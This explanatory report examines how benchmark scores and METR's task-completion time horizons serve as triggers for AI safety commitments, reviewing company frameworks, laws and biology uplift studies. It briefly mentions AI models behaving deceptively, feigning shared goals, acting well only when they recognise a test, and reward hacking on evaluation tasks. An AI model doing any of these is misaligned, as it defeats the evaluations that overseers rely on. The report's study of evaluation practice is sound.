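# Public benchmark scores and task-horizon measures as triggers for AI commitments

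## What is a capability trigger?

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that requires safeguards if an AI model has a dangerous ability, and delays work on the model until those safeguards are ready. For example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that customers can't easily get that help from it. Leading AI companies began to publish policies along these lines in late 2023. A capability trigger is the observable result that puts the "then" part into force. It could be the verdict of a panel of experts or a number that anyone can look up, such as a model's score on a public exam.

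Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined the AI company Anthropic, gave the general form in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." His worked example makes the weapons rule more exact. Capability X is advising a malicious actor so well that they have a substantial chance, say above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The imagined actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A developer could offer such a model only with protections that a determined person reliably fails to get around. It would also have to keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where terrorists are very unlikely to reach them, because anyone who copies the weights can strip out the model's safeguards. A developer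 that cannot do both should not even store the model.

People who disagree about when, or whether, AI will become dangerous can all sign a rule like this. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued that such a rule imposes no restrictions until there is evidence for them, and that until then companies only have to write a plan and keep testing. But Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he thought such rules were poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents.

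Three months later Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six abilities that might deserve such a rule:

- advising a non-expert on a chemical or biological weapon
- lifting a mid-sized state's chemical or biological weapons programme to a far higher level
- making professional persuasion much cheaper for the same effect
- lifting a mid-sized state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services
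- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software vulnerabilities
- automating AI research, or dramatically accelerating it

An ability made the list only if it might emerge fairly soon and figured in a plausible account of how harm would occur. The harm had to be very large, meaning a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The safeguards had to be hard to build, since a developer can adopt an easy safeguard without waiting for a trigger. The description of the ability also had to be precise enough to guide the design of a test.

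### The danger, the threshold and the trigger

People easily confuse the harm they fear, the ability that would make it likely, and the evidence that is collected. In the weapons example, the harm is an attack. The ability is coaching a novice to success, which company policies usually call a capability threshold and Karnofsky calls a tripwire. The trigger is the evidence, which might be a score on a virology exam.

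Other industries often set limits on harm itself. American aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) would like AI companies to define similar limits, but they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They recommend that companies use the limits to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. Capability thresholds don't capture all of the risk, however, because the danger of an ability also depends on how many people want to misuse it, what means they have and how well society has prepared. Karnofsky gives the example that if suppliers restricted DNA synthesis tightly enough, even expert advice might not enable anyone to build a weapon.

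Test scores are also an imperfect measure of ability, and the best-documented example is in biology. By mid-2025, leading large language models (LLMs, the systems behind AI chatbots) outperformed human experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. A trigger set at "beats the experts on a virology exam" would have fired. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study from that summer in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, attempting tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading models with their safety filters off. Few participants completed the core sequence of tasks, with 5.2% succeeding in the group with LLMs and 6.6%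 in the group without. On this evidence, the trigger would have been a false alarm, because the ability it was meant to detect was absent.

The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that LLM access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are consistent with a modest benefit but probably not with a very large one.

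*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice. This would explain the lack of uplift without assuming that laboratory work needs practical skill that text cannot convey. In one task, 60 people in the LLM group requested materials, but only 29 of them used both the right DNA fragments and the right method, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If that is right, an exam-based trigger in mid-2025 would have been early more than wrong. Whether an early trigger is a false alarm or a useful warning depends on how long the safeguards take to build.

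The same exam can also miss an ability that the model has. In the simplest case, the developer has trained the model to refuse questions about viruses. The model then scores badly even though it can answer them, and a user who gets past the refusals gets the answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among leading developers, lists several other ways this can happen. A model may fail today and pass next year with tools that do not exist yet. Two models that each fail alone may succeed together if one is good at ideas and the other at carrying them out.

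### Benchmarks, scores and lines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that different models can be compared on the same work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced a typical benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which an AI system has to interpret raw data from laboratory experiments. The simplest scoring rule is the share of tasks that a model gets right. Other rules are more detailed. Each task in *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on work that combines biology and software, has several criteria, and a model earns partial credit for each one it meets. The results are then compared with those of human experts on the same tasks, which gives the scores some meaning outside the test.

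If a commitment relies on a public measure, outsiders need to know how the score is produced and be able to obtain one themselves or rely on an independent body that does. Publishing a score is not enough, since a company can announce one that nobody else can reproduce. The questions may still have to stay secret, because questions on the open web end up in training data, and a model can then score well from memory.

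Most of these measures are continuous, or nearly so. A benchmark score runs from 0 to 100%, while the time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of task that a model can complete, has no upper limit. But a commitment needs a yes or a no, so somebody has to set a threshold, and chance matters near it. For example, on a test of 100 tasks worth one point each, a model with a 60% chance of completing each task will score between about 50 and 70 in 95% of runs. If the threshold is 60, the trigger has a roughly even chance of firing.

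A threshold also discards information. The main result of the laboratory trial was pass or fail, and it showed no benefit from LLMs. But when Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, the group with LLMs was ahead on 21 of them. A continuous measure detects such differences before anyone reaches a threshold, though it has no natural point at which to set one.

### Ruling out and ruling in

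Nobody can run the decisive experiment, in which novices try to make and release a real weapon. Most tests therefore use much easier tasks, which are better for ruling out a dangerous capability than for showing that a model has it. If coaching a novice through weapons production requires a sound knowledge of virology, a model that fails a virology exam cannot do the coaching, but one that passes has met only one of many requirements.

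A test result multiplies the odds that a model has the dangerous ability by the chance of that result if the model has the ability, divided by the chance of it if the model does not. If the test is truly easier than the dangerous task, a model with the ability almost always passes, so a fail brings the odds close to zero. A pass multiplies the odds by about one over the share of models without the ability that also pass. If one in ten of those models passes, the odds rise about tenfold, but if nine in ten pass, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.1, so a pass is very weak evidence of the ability.

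A model's failure at the easier task is reassuring only if the testers made a serious effort to get its best performance and the task really is a prerequisite for the harder one. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test of whether a model can think up new biological threats. A model might fail it and still help an attacker in some way that nobody tested.

When it revised its safety policy in February, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes don't make a strong case that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Longer studies have not resolved this ambiguity, partly because stronger models are out by the time the results arrive. For example, Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025, two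 new models came out during it, and the paper appeared in February 2026.

Karnofsky partly anticipated this in his December 2024 sketch, where he wrote that easy tests would stop giving either reassurance or clear signs of danger as models improved. He proposed the "limit eval", the hardest test of an ability that anyone could in principle run and use. For example, a test could check whether a model can coach an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Passing would not prove the danger, but no better test would be left, so he thought developers should then act as if the ability were probably present. By February 2026, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he was more pessimistic. He thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough for the evidence to persuade governments.

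Whoever writes a trigger therefore has to choose whether it should respond to the loss of reassurance that a model is safe or to positive evidence of danger. Karnofsky's original primer leaned towards the former, with a "buffer" that brings in the safeguards when tests suggest that the ability is near. That seems right where the safeguards impose little burden or are easy to undo. It is much harder to defend where the commitment is to halt development, because a false alarm becomes very disruptive and rivals who have not agreed to stop will carry on. A trigger therefore has to be more reliable when the response it sets off is more drastic.

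### The case for a public measure, and against

The strongest reason to use a public measure is that otherwise a company has to judge its own product. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and that criteria fixed in advance make this harder. Karnofsky has described this pressure from inside Anthropic, whose earlier policy would have required it to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Letting outsiders rerun the test gives some protection against that pressure. A public measure also lets a developer that fears losing ground by stopping alone promise to stop at the same threshold as its rivals. This only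 works if they all test in the same way, but the Frontier Model Forum reports that developers currently run and score the same benchmarks inconsistently.

However, the best-known public tests measure general ability, while the commitments are about particular dangers. The same report acknowledges that benchmarks often connect only indirectly to real-world risk, and that few people check whether they measure what they are supposed to. Cybersecurity tests typically use "capture the flag" exercises, puzzles that cover a limited part of what an attacker does. Even within biology, results depend on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked entirely at a computer, and LLMs raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a far clearer benefit than laboratory studies found. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws the same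 contrast between digital and physical work.

General measures can still be useful. Scores in different subjects tend to rise together, so a jump on a general test is a reason to look more closely at the specific ones. The objection is also much weaker for AI research, one of Karnofsky's six abilities. His threshold for it includes any dramatic acceleration of AI progress compared with the pace of 2022–2024, so the general rate of improvement is what needs to be tracked.

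### Five tests of a trigger

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) evaluates training compute as a trigger against a list of desirable features. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, and the European Union's AI Act uses it to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Most of the paper's criteria also apply to benchmarks and time horizons, and this report adds one more.

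1. Does the measure track the danger? Training compute does so loosely, and more loosely each year, as better methods get the same ability out of fewer calculations. That is why Heim and Koessler would use it only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look.
2. Does it fire in time? A developer can estimate compute before training starts. A benchmark needs a model to test, and a laboratory trial needs months on top of that. The warning has to come early enough to build whatever the "then" requires.
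3. Can outsiders check it? The companies that rent out computing power can confirm how much a developer used without learning its secrets. With a benchmark, outsiders need access to the model, which they may not have before release.
4. Can it be gamed? Developers normally want high benchmark scores, and most worries about cheating concern inflated ones. A trigger adds the opposite temptation, since a half-hearted test keeps a model under the line. Compute is fairly safe from this, because a developer that trains with less of it generally ends up with a weaker model.
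5. Does it have room left to rise? This is the addition. Compute has no maximum, so Heim and Koessler had no need to ask, but every benchmark stops at 100% and many stop being informative well before that. Leading models already match or exceed human experts on *ABC-Bench*, so a line drawn at expert level there would no longer separate next year's models from this year's.

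## Who has tied commitments to benchmark scores?

Very few developers have tied commitments to benchmark scores. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a frontier safety framework, a policy that links a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it needs. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares all twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It names xAI, which makes the Grok models, and Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, as two that rely heavily on benchmark numbers, unlike most of the others. METR has also drafted a numerical policy for other companies to copy.

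### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

Thorough tests for dangerous abilities are expensive, and a model much weaker than those already on sale is unlikely to add much danger. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft from December 2024 or later, therefore exempts a developer from such tests while its best model meets three conditions. The model must score below one set of limits on general benchmarks and below a second set on benchmarks related to weapons, hacking and AI research. The developer must also not have trained it specially on chemical or biological data.

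METR left the limits blank for each company to fill in. Beside each blank it printed the scores of known models and, for some tests, of human experts. These are some of the rows:

| Area | Benchmark | Model must score below | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | MMLU, an exam in many academic subjects | blank | GPT-4o 85.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.3%, o1 91.8% |
| Mathematics | MATH | blank | Grok 2 76.1%, GPT-4o 76.6% |
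| Weapons | ProtocolQA, on repairing laboratory protocols | blank | GPT-4o 57.4%, o1-preview 73.1%, human experts 79% |
| Weapons | BioLP-bench, on finding a planted mistake in a protocol | blank | GPT-4o 20%, o1 33%, average expert 38.4% |
| AI research | LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems | blank | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

In the template, METR advises companies to set the general limits below the state of the art of early 2024, and the hazard-related limits well below the scores of both the experts and the reference models. Several of the reference models are newer than early 2024, so a company that followed this advice would have to set its limits some way below their scores. METR reasons that simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for dangerous abilities, and that a low limit errs on the side of safety. A low limit also does little harm here, because a false alarm only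 leads to some extra testing.

The exemption ends as soon as a model reaches any one of the limits. The company must tell its chief executive, its staff and an outside auditor, and then test the model thoroughly. It repeats the tests at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods) of the last one tested. If the tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, the company must put the matching safeguards in place or stop development until it can. It must also stop if, four weeks into testing, it can't confirm that its security is good enough for the model.

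The benchmark scores therefore only determine when to look more closely. For the dangerous abilities themselves, the template calls for companies to publish two more numbers. An "early warning threshold" is a score below which the company is confident that the ability is absent. A "hazardous capability indicator" is the company's best estimate of what a model with the ability would score. A score between the two leaves it uncertain whether the model has the ability, and publishing both numbers at least shows how wide that uncertain range is.

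### Magic's coding score

Magic tied a commitment to a benchmark score in its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Readiness Policy, which was already public when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) came out in August 2024. If Magic's models "exceed a threshold of 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench" at the end of a training run, the company must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy before it releases the model or develops it much further. If the tests aren't ready by then, Magic promises, "we will halt further model development until our dangerous capability evaluations are ready."

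Magic's 50% threshold was close to what leading models could do at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8%, the reference score in METR's template, on problems from April to June 2024. Two years later, Microsoft AI (2026) reported 87.7% for MAI-Thinking-1, which it compares with models of similar size, not the largest ones. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because LiveCodeBench has gone through several versions and Microsoft AI used the sixth. Magic's clause doesn't name a version, which is a weakness because a model might score above 50% on one set of problems and below it on the next.

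The trigger covers only Magic's own models, and it had probably not been met by December 2025. The policy METR quoted that month still contained illustrative capability levels and a promise to develop detailed tests. If a model had passed 50%, the policy should have included those tests. Outsiders can't be sure, because the rule applies at the end of training, when only Magic knows the score.

### xAI's limits

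xAI (2025) went further than Magic in a draft risk management framework dated 20 February, which gave example limits on six benchmarks of dangerous knowledge and skill. Safeguards would be "adequate only if Grok's performance on the relevant benchmarks is within stated thresholds", and xAI intended to have adequate safeguards before general release. The draft printed scores that existing models had already reached on four of the tests, and METR's template supplies them for ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench.

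| Benchmark | xAI's example limit | Human experts | A model already above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (practical laboratory questions) | 15% | 22.1% | Best model in January 2025, 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio (multiple choice, hazardous biology) | 65% | not given | GPT-4, 82.2% |
| ProtocolQA | 50% | 79% | GPT-4o, 57.4% |
| BioLP-bench | 20% | 38.4% | o1, 33% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 30% | not given | Leading model in 2024, 35% |
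| WMDP-Cyber (multiple choice, hazardous hacking knowledge) | 50% | not given | GPT-4, 55.3% |

All six limits were below scores that other companies' models had already achieved. Limits that low make little sense as a way to detect new abilities. They make more sense if they applied to Grok with its safeguards on, since a model that knows virology but refuses to discuss it would score low and pass. The draft describes the benchmarks as measures of both dangerous ability and resistance to helping with harm, but one score can't separate the two, because a low score might come from lack of knowledge or from refusals.

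The draft also had two large gaps. First, xAI wrote each limit as "X%" with an example beside it, and left the actual limits to a later version. Second, it allowed for releases where "the expected benefits may outweigh the risks on a particular benchmark", such as a model with strong hacking skills that would help defenders more than attackers. That exception is reasonable, but it lets the company that wants to release the model decide when it applies.

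xAI had planned an update within three months. It took six, and Grok 4 came out in between, in July 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's limits, and that xAI released it without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. xAI could answer that the limits were examples and that the draft covered only models "not currently in development". Even so, one of its models passed the published lines, and the next version of the policy no longer had them.

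In that version, dated 20 August, xAI (2025) still listed most of the same benchmarks but set two limits, both on how a model behaves. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on an internal test that outsiders can't run. Its rate of dishonesty also had to be below 50% on MASK, a public benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts itself when someone pressures it to lie.

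xAI (2025) kept both limits when it revised the policy on 30 December. The version in force since 30 June 2026 has no such limits and names no benchmark. xAI (2026) now bases its final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Its assessment of the danger rose over the same period. In December it cited outside assessments that its models were worse at hacking than a human professional, but by June it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help.

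### Thresholds in words

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, also had a numerical trigger. Under the policy, which METR's 2024 survey quotes, a 50% success rate on a list of tasks counted as an early sign that a model could copy itself and survive without human help. That result would have required the next level of safeguards. Within about a year, Anthropic had replaced the tasks, which it called placeholders, with an assessment it considered stronger. It later acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment before such a change.

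The current frameworks of the three best-known developers define dangerous abilities in words. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, current in 2025, described one threshold as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year matters because each new model would look like a small step beyond the last if it were compared with today's tools. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "Critical Capability Levels", and its level for weapons refers to extra expected harm "at severe scale".

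These policies still use test scores, but as evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking, explains the usual method. Testers give the model tasks related to the dangerous ability and choose a result that would suggest the model is still some distance from the threshold, such as several months of progress. Graded results, with milestones inside each task, are better for this than a pass or fail. The method still requires a number, but the company can change it without changing the policy. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's document doesn't discuss the details of its capability tests.

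Microsoft says wording of this kind offers "important flexibility" while the science is young. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, its highest level, in an upcoming model called Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal test results and expert opinion. Flexibility helped here, because a fixed score on an old benchmark could hardly have captured that mix of evidence. But nobody outside the company could have predicted the decision from the published policy, or checked it.

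Judging whether a model has reached a threshold also gets harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out needed "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so in effect it took one of the threshold's precautions without settling whether the threshold had been reached.

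G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, presumes that its model is safe on a given capability if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that thorough tests have placed "definitively below the capability threshold". Otherwise, G42 investigates in depth unless its preliminary tests can rule the capability out. This method needs no fixed percentage and uses benchmarks to rule capabilities out, which is what they do best. But it depends on another organisation's verdict, and if developers can no longer clear their newest models, G42 has to keep comparing its own against the last one they cleared.

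Stelling and colleagues, at the French nonprofit SaferAI, graded all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. xAI and Magic, which tie commitments to benchmark scores, were both below the median, with 16% and 11%. Even on risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the grading that covers thresholds, xAI's 21% only matched Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores.

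One reason is that the criteria reward a complete chain of reasoning, in which a company states how much risk it accepts, which result would signal that risk, which standard its safeguards must then meet, and why meeting it is enough. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they accept, which a benchmark limit alone doesn't specify. The grades are limited as evidence because they reflect what a policy contains, not whether its thresholds are set at sensible levels, and because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

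### What the law counts

No major AI law uses a benchmark score as its main trigger. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those that match or exceed the most advanced models. A model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, though its developer can argue that it is an exception. The European Commission can also add models below that threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act that include benchmark results, model size, training data and number of users. The Act doesn't specify which benchmarks count or what score is high enough.

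California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. The law does not use benchmarks to define a frontier model. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Legislators had good practical reasons to base thresholds on training compute. A company can work out its compute before training starts, so it knows in advance whether a law applies to it. Unlike a benchmark score, the figure doesn't depend on prompts, tools or who runs the test. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms, which can't afford such large training runs. A benchmark written into a statute could be obsolete before the statute took effect, as xAI's example limits would have been. However, compute is only a loose guide to ability, and the AI Act's preamble provides for regulators to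 adjust the threshold and supplement it with benchmarks.

Both systems use compute only to determine who must have a policy, and leave the companies to decide what counts as dangerous. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its own thresholds. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, companies set "measurable" levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* quotes a complaint from the Future Society, a nonprofit, that companies had won "unilateral discretion over the most fundamental aspects of risk management".

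SB 53 may discourage developers from putting numerical limits in their frameworks, because a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation, but it is much easier to prove that a model exceeded 30% on Cybench than that it gave "meaningful" help. xAI's record is mixed evidence. It kept its two limits in the version it wrote to comply with SB 53, two days before the law took effect. It dropped them in the next version, which uses the vocabulary of the EU code, even though the code calls for measurable levels.

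### Would the lines have worked?

We can now ask when models passed each threshold and whether a warning at that point would have helped. The table covers the leading models from any company, as if every company had made the same commitment.

| Line | When models passed it | Would firing have been useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Magic: 50% on LiveCodeBench | After mid-2024, and by a wide margin by June 2026 | Yes. The response was to prepare tests, which costs little |
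| xAI draft: 65% on WMDP-Bio and 50% on WMDP-Cyber | With GPT-4, first released in March 2023 | No. Almost every leading model since then would have set it off |
| xAI draft: 50% on ProtocolQA and 20% on BioLP-bench | During 2024 | As a signal to start building safeguards, yes |
| xAI draft: 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test | By January 2025 | Yes, but perhaps with too little notice |
| xAI draft: 30% on Cybench | During 2024, and by xAI's own Grok 4 in July 2025 | As a reason for harder tests, yes. As a bar to release, doubtful |

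The verdicts on biology depend on when strong safeguards became necessary, which is still disputed. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections against weapons misuse as a precaution, because it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 found no clear benefit for novices. Whichever of these events is used as the reference point, the WMDP-Bio line would have been triggered about two years too soon.

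The virology line looks better placed, but it may have left little time to prepare. Anthropic was already building its stricter protections in October 2024 and switched them on in May 2025, so they took at least seven months. A warning in January 2025 would have come only four months before that switch. Models may well have passed 15% earlier, though, since the best one had reached 35.4% by January.

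For hacking, the gap is longer. Models passed the Cybench threshold in 2024, when the leading model solved 35% of the puzzles within ten attempts at each, and OpenAI's warning about Astra came in August 2026. A rule requiring harder and more realistic tests would have been well worth having, but one blocking every release between those dates would have kept many useful products off the market.

### Lines that nobody wrote down

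Some people who favour a pause in AI development propose "retroactive" if-then commitments, which means working out what rule a careful person would have written in, say, 2020, and acting on it now. Such a rule might have called for a pause if AI systems behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' goals. Models have since done these things, or come close, and development has continued. Supporters don't think it matters much whether a particular model strictly met the condition, because they think caution is needed once a system looks potentially dangerous. They want companies to stop at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

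The idea is attractive because it guards against loosening the threshold later. People get used to each new ability, and a company with a product to sell has a strong incentive to decide that the old threshold was too strict. Much less money depended on where the threshold was set in 2020.

The usual reply is that early thresholds were badly placed because nobody knew in what order abilities would arrive. The laboratory trial suggests that mid-2025 models couldn't coach a novice through making a virus, or at least didn't help very much, though many people would once have guessed that a model that outscored expert virologists could. Reconstructing rules that nobody wrote raises a further problem, because whoever does it already knows what models can do and can choose conditions that models have met. A list of triggers published in 2020 would be far stronger evidence.

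The objection that a threshold was set too low is sound in particular cases, but it can also be used to excuse crossing any threshold. If a company treats the lack of a disaster as proof that a threshold was too low, no threshold will ever constrain it. The company should need separate evidence that the ability is less dangerous than people had assumed, and the biology trial is a rare case where somebody collected such evidence. This evidence is harder to get for deception, because a model might behave well in tests only because it has recognised them.

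Companies sometimes have honest reasons to withdraw a commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better on balance for a company to admit constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. But Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks had become weaker without a clear justification, which leaves outsiders unable to tell a sensible correction from a retreat. METR's template would require a committee to approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the company to log and publicly justify changes to the scores it treats as warning signs. Under the template, xAI would have had to explain in August 2025 why it had removed its six limits.

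## How is a task-completion time horizon measured, and how precise is it?

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as an amount of human work. This is meant to be easier to interpret than a score of 30% on a set of hacking puzzles, which means little to anyone who hasn't seen the puzzles. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. A company could promise, for example, to act before any model can do a week of an engineer's work, and a board member or minister would have some idea of what that meant.

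The hours in a time horizon are the time people take to do a task, used as a measure of its difficulty. The name can suggest the length of time an AI can work unattended, a misreading that METR corrects in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its results. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### From a stopwatch to a curve

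The version of the test that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. They come from three collections: SWAA (66 very short tasks), HCAST (157 tasks) and RE-Bench (five long research-engineering problems). Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result as a pass or a fail.

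METR pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, have never seen the project before, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's human time. If one expert needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while an ordinary average would be two and a half. If nobody has tried a task, or nobody has succeeded, a researcher estimates the time.

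METR then connects the AI model to a scaffold, which gives it tools and runs it step by step, and has it attempt each task six to eight times. Reviewers look for reward hacks and rescore the affected attempts. The process takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't promise to cover every release. In mid-2026 it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a published horizon, so a commitment that relied on these figures would have had none to use for either model.

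Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. This is the S-shaped curve that statisticians commonly use for yes-or-no outcomes. If t is the human time in minutes and p is the chance that the model succeeds, then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b log₂ t)))

METR fits a and b to the passes and fails. A larger b means success falls off more quickly as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when a = b log₂ t, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. METR also reduces the weight of tasks that resemble each other, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts only as much as four unrelated ones.

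Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours, or 240 minutes, and b is 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, which requires a − b log₂ t to equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 halvings below the 50% horizon. That makes it about 48 minutes. The same curve gives a prediction for every other length of task:

| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
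|---|---|
| 1 minute 11 seconds | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

A commitment that mentions "a four-hour time horizon" without a success rate is therefore ambiguous by a factor of five or more. The right rate depends on the danger. An attacker who can try a hundred times may need only a model that succeeds one time in five, while a company that wants to hand over its research needs a much more reliable one. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

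Even the 80% horizon can be unreliable. METR (2026) pointed out in a January note on the method's limitations that a curve with only two adjustable parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the data separately. If a new model improves only on the hardest tasks, the fitted curve gets flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it does no worse on any task. A more capable model could then be further than its predecessor from meeting a trigger based on the 80% horizon.

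A model with a 50% horizon of a given length can reliably succeed at some tasks of that length and reliably fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it first put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which kinds of task a model is good at can choose those and succeed much more than half the time. For misuse, this is more worrying than an even chance at every task, and the horizon figure alone doesn't show it.

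### How fast have horizons grown?

METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which found that the longest horizon among AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR revised the original test, now called TH1, and named the new version TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was easy to cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

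METR then measured 14 models again. The table shows some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and runs and refitting the curve each time, to see how much the result depends on which tasks were in the test.

| Model | 50% horizon on TH1 | 50% horizon on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
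| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes (28 to 94) | 60 minutes (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 minutes (48 to 165) | 121 minutes (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours (1.1 to 4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 21) | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |

The trend got steeper even though the models were the same, because old models came out weaker on the new tasks and recent ones came out stronger. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. Only the long-run figure, from 2019 onwards, stayed at about 196 days, and that comparison used the oldest models' results from TH1.

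METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection rules. The change in doubling time is within the statistical margin of error. But a rule that took effect when the doubling time since 2023 dropped below 150 days would have been triggered in January 2026 because the task list had changed. Such a rule therefore needs to specify the version of the test as well as the threshold.

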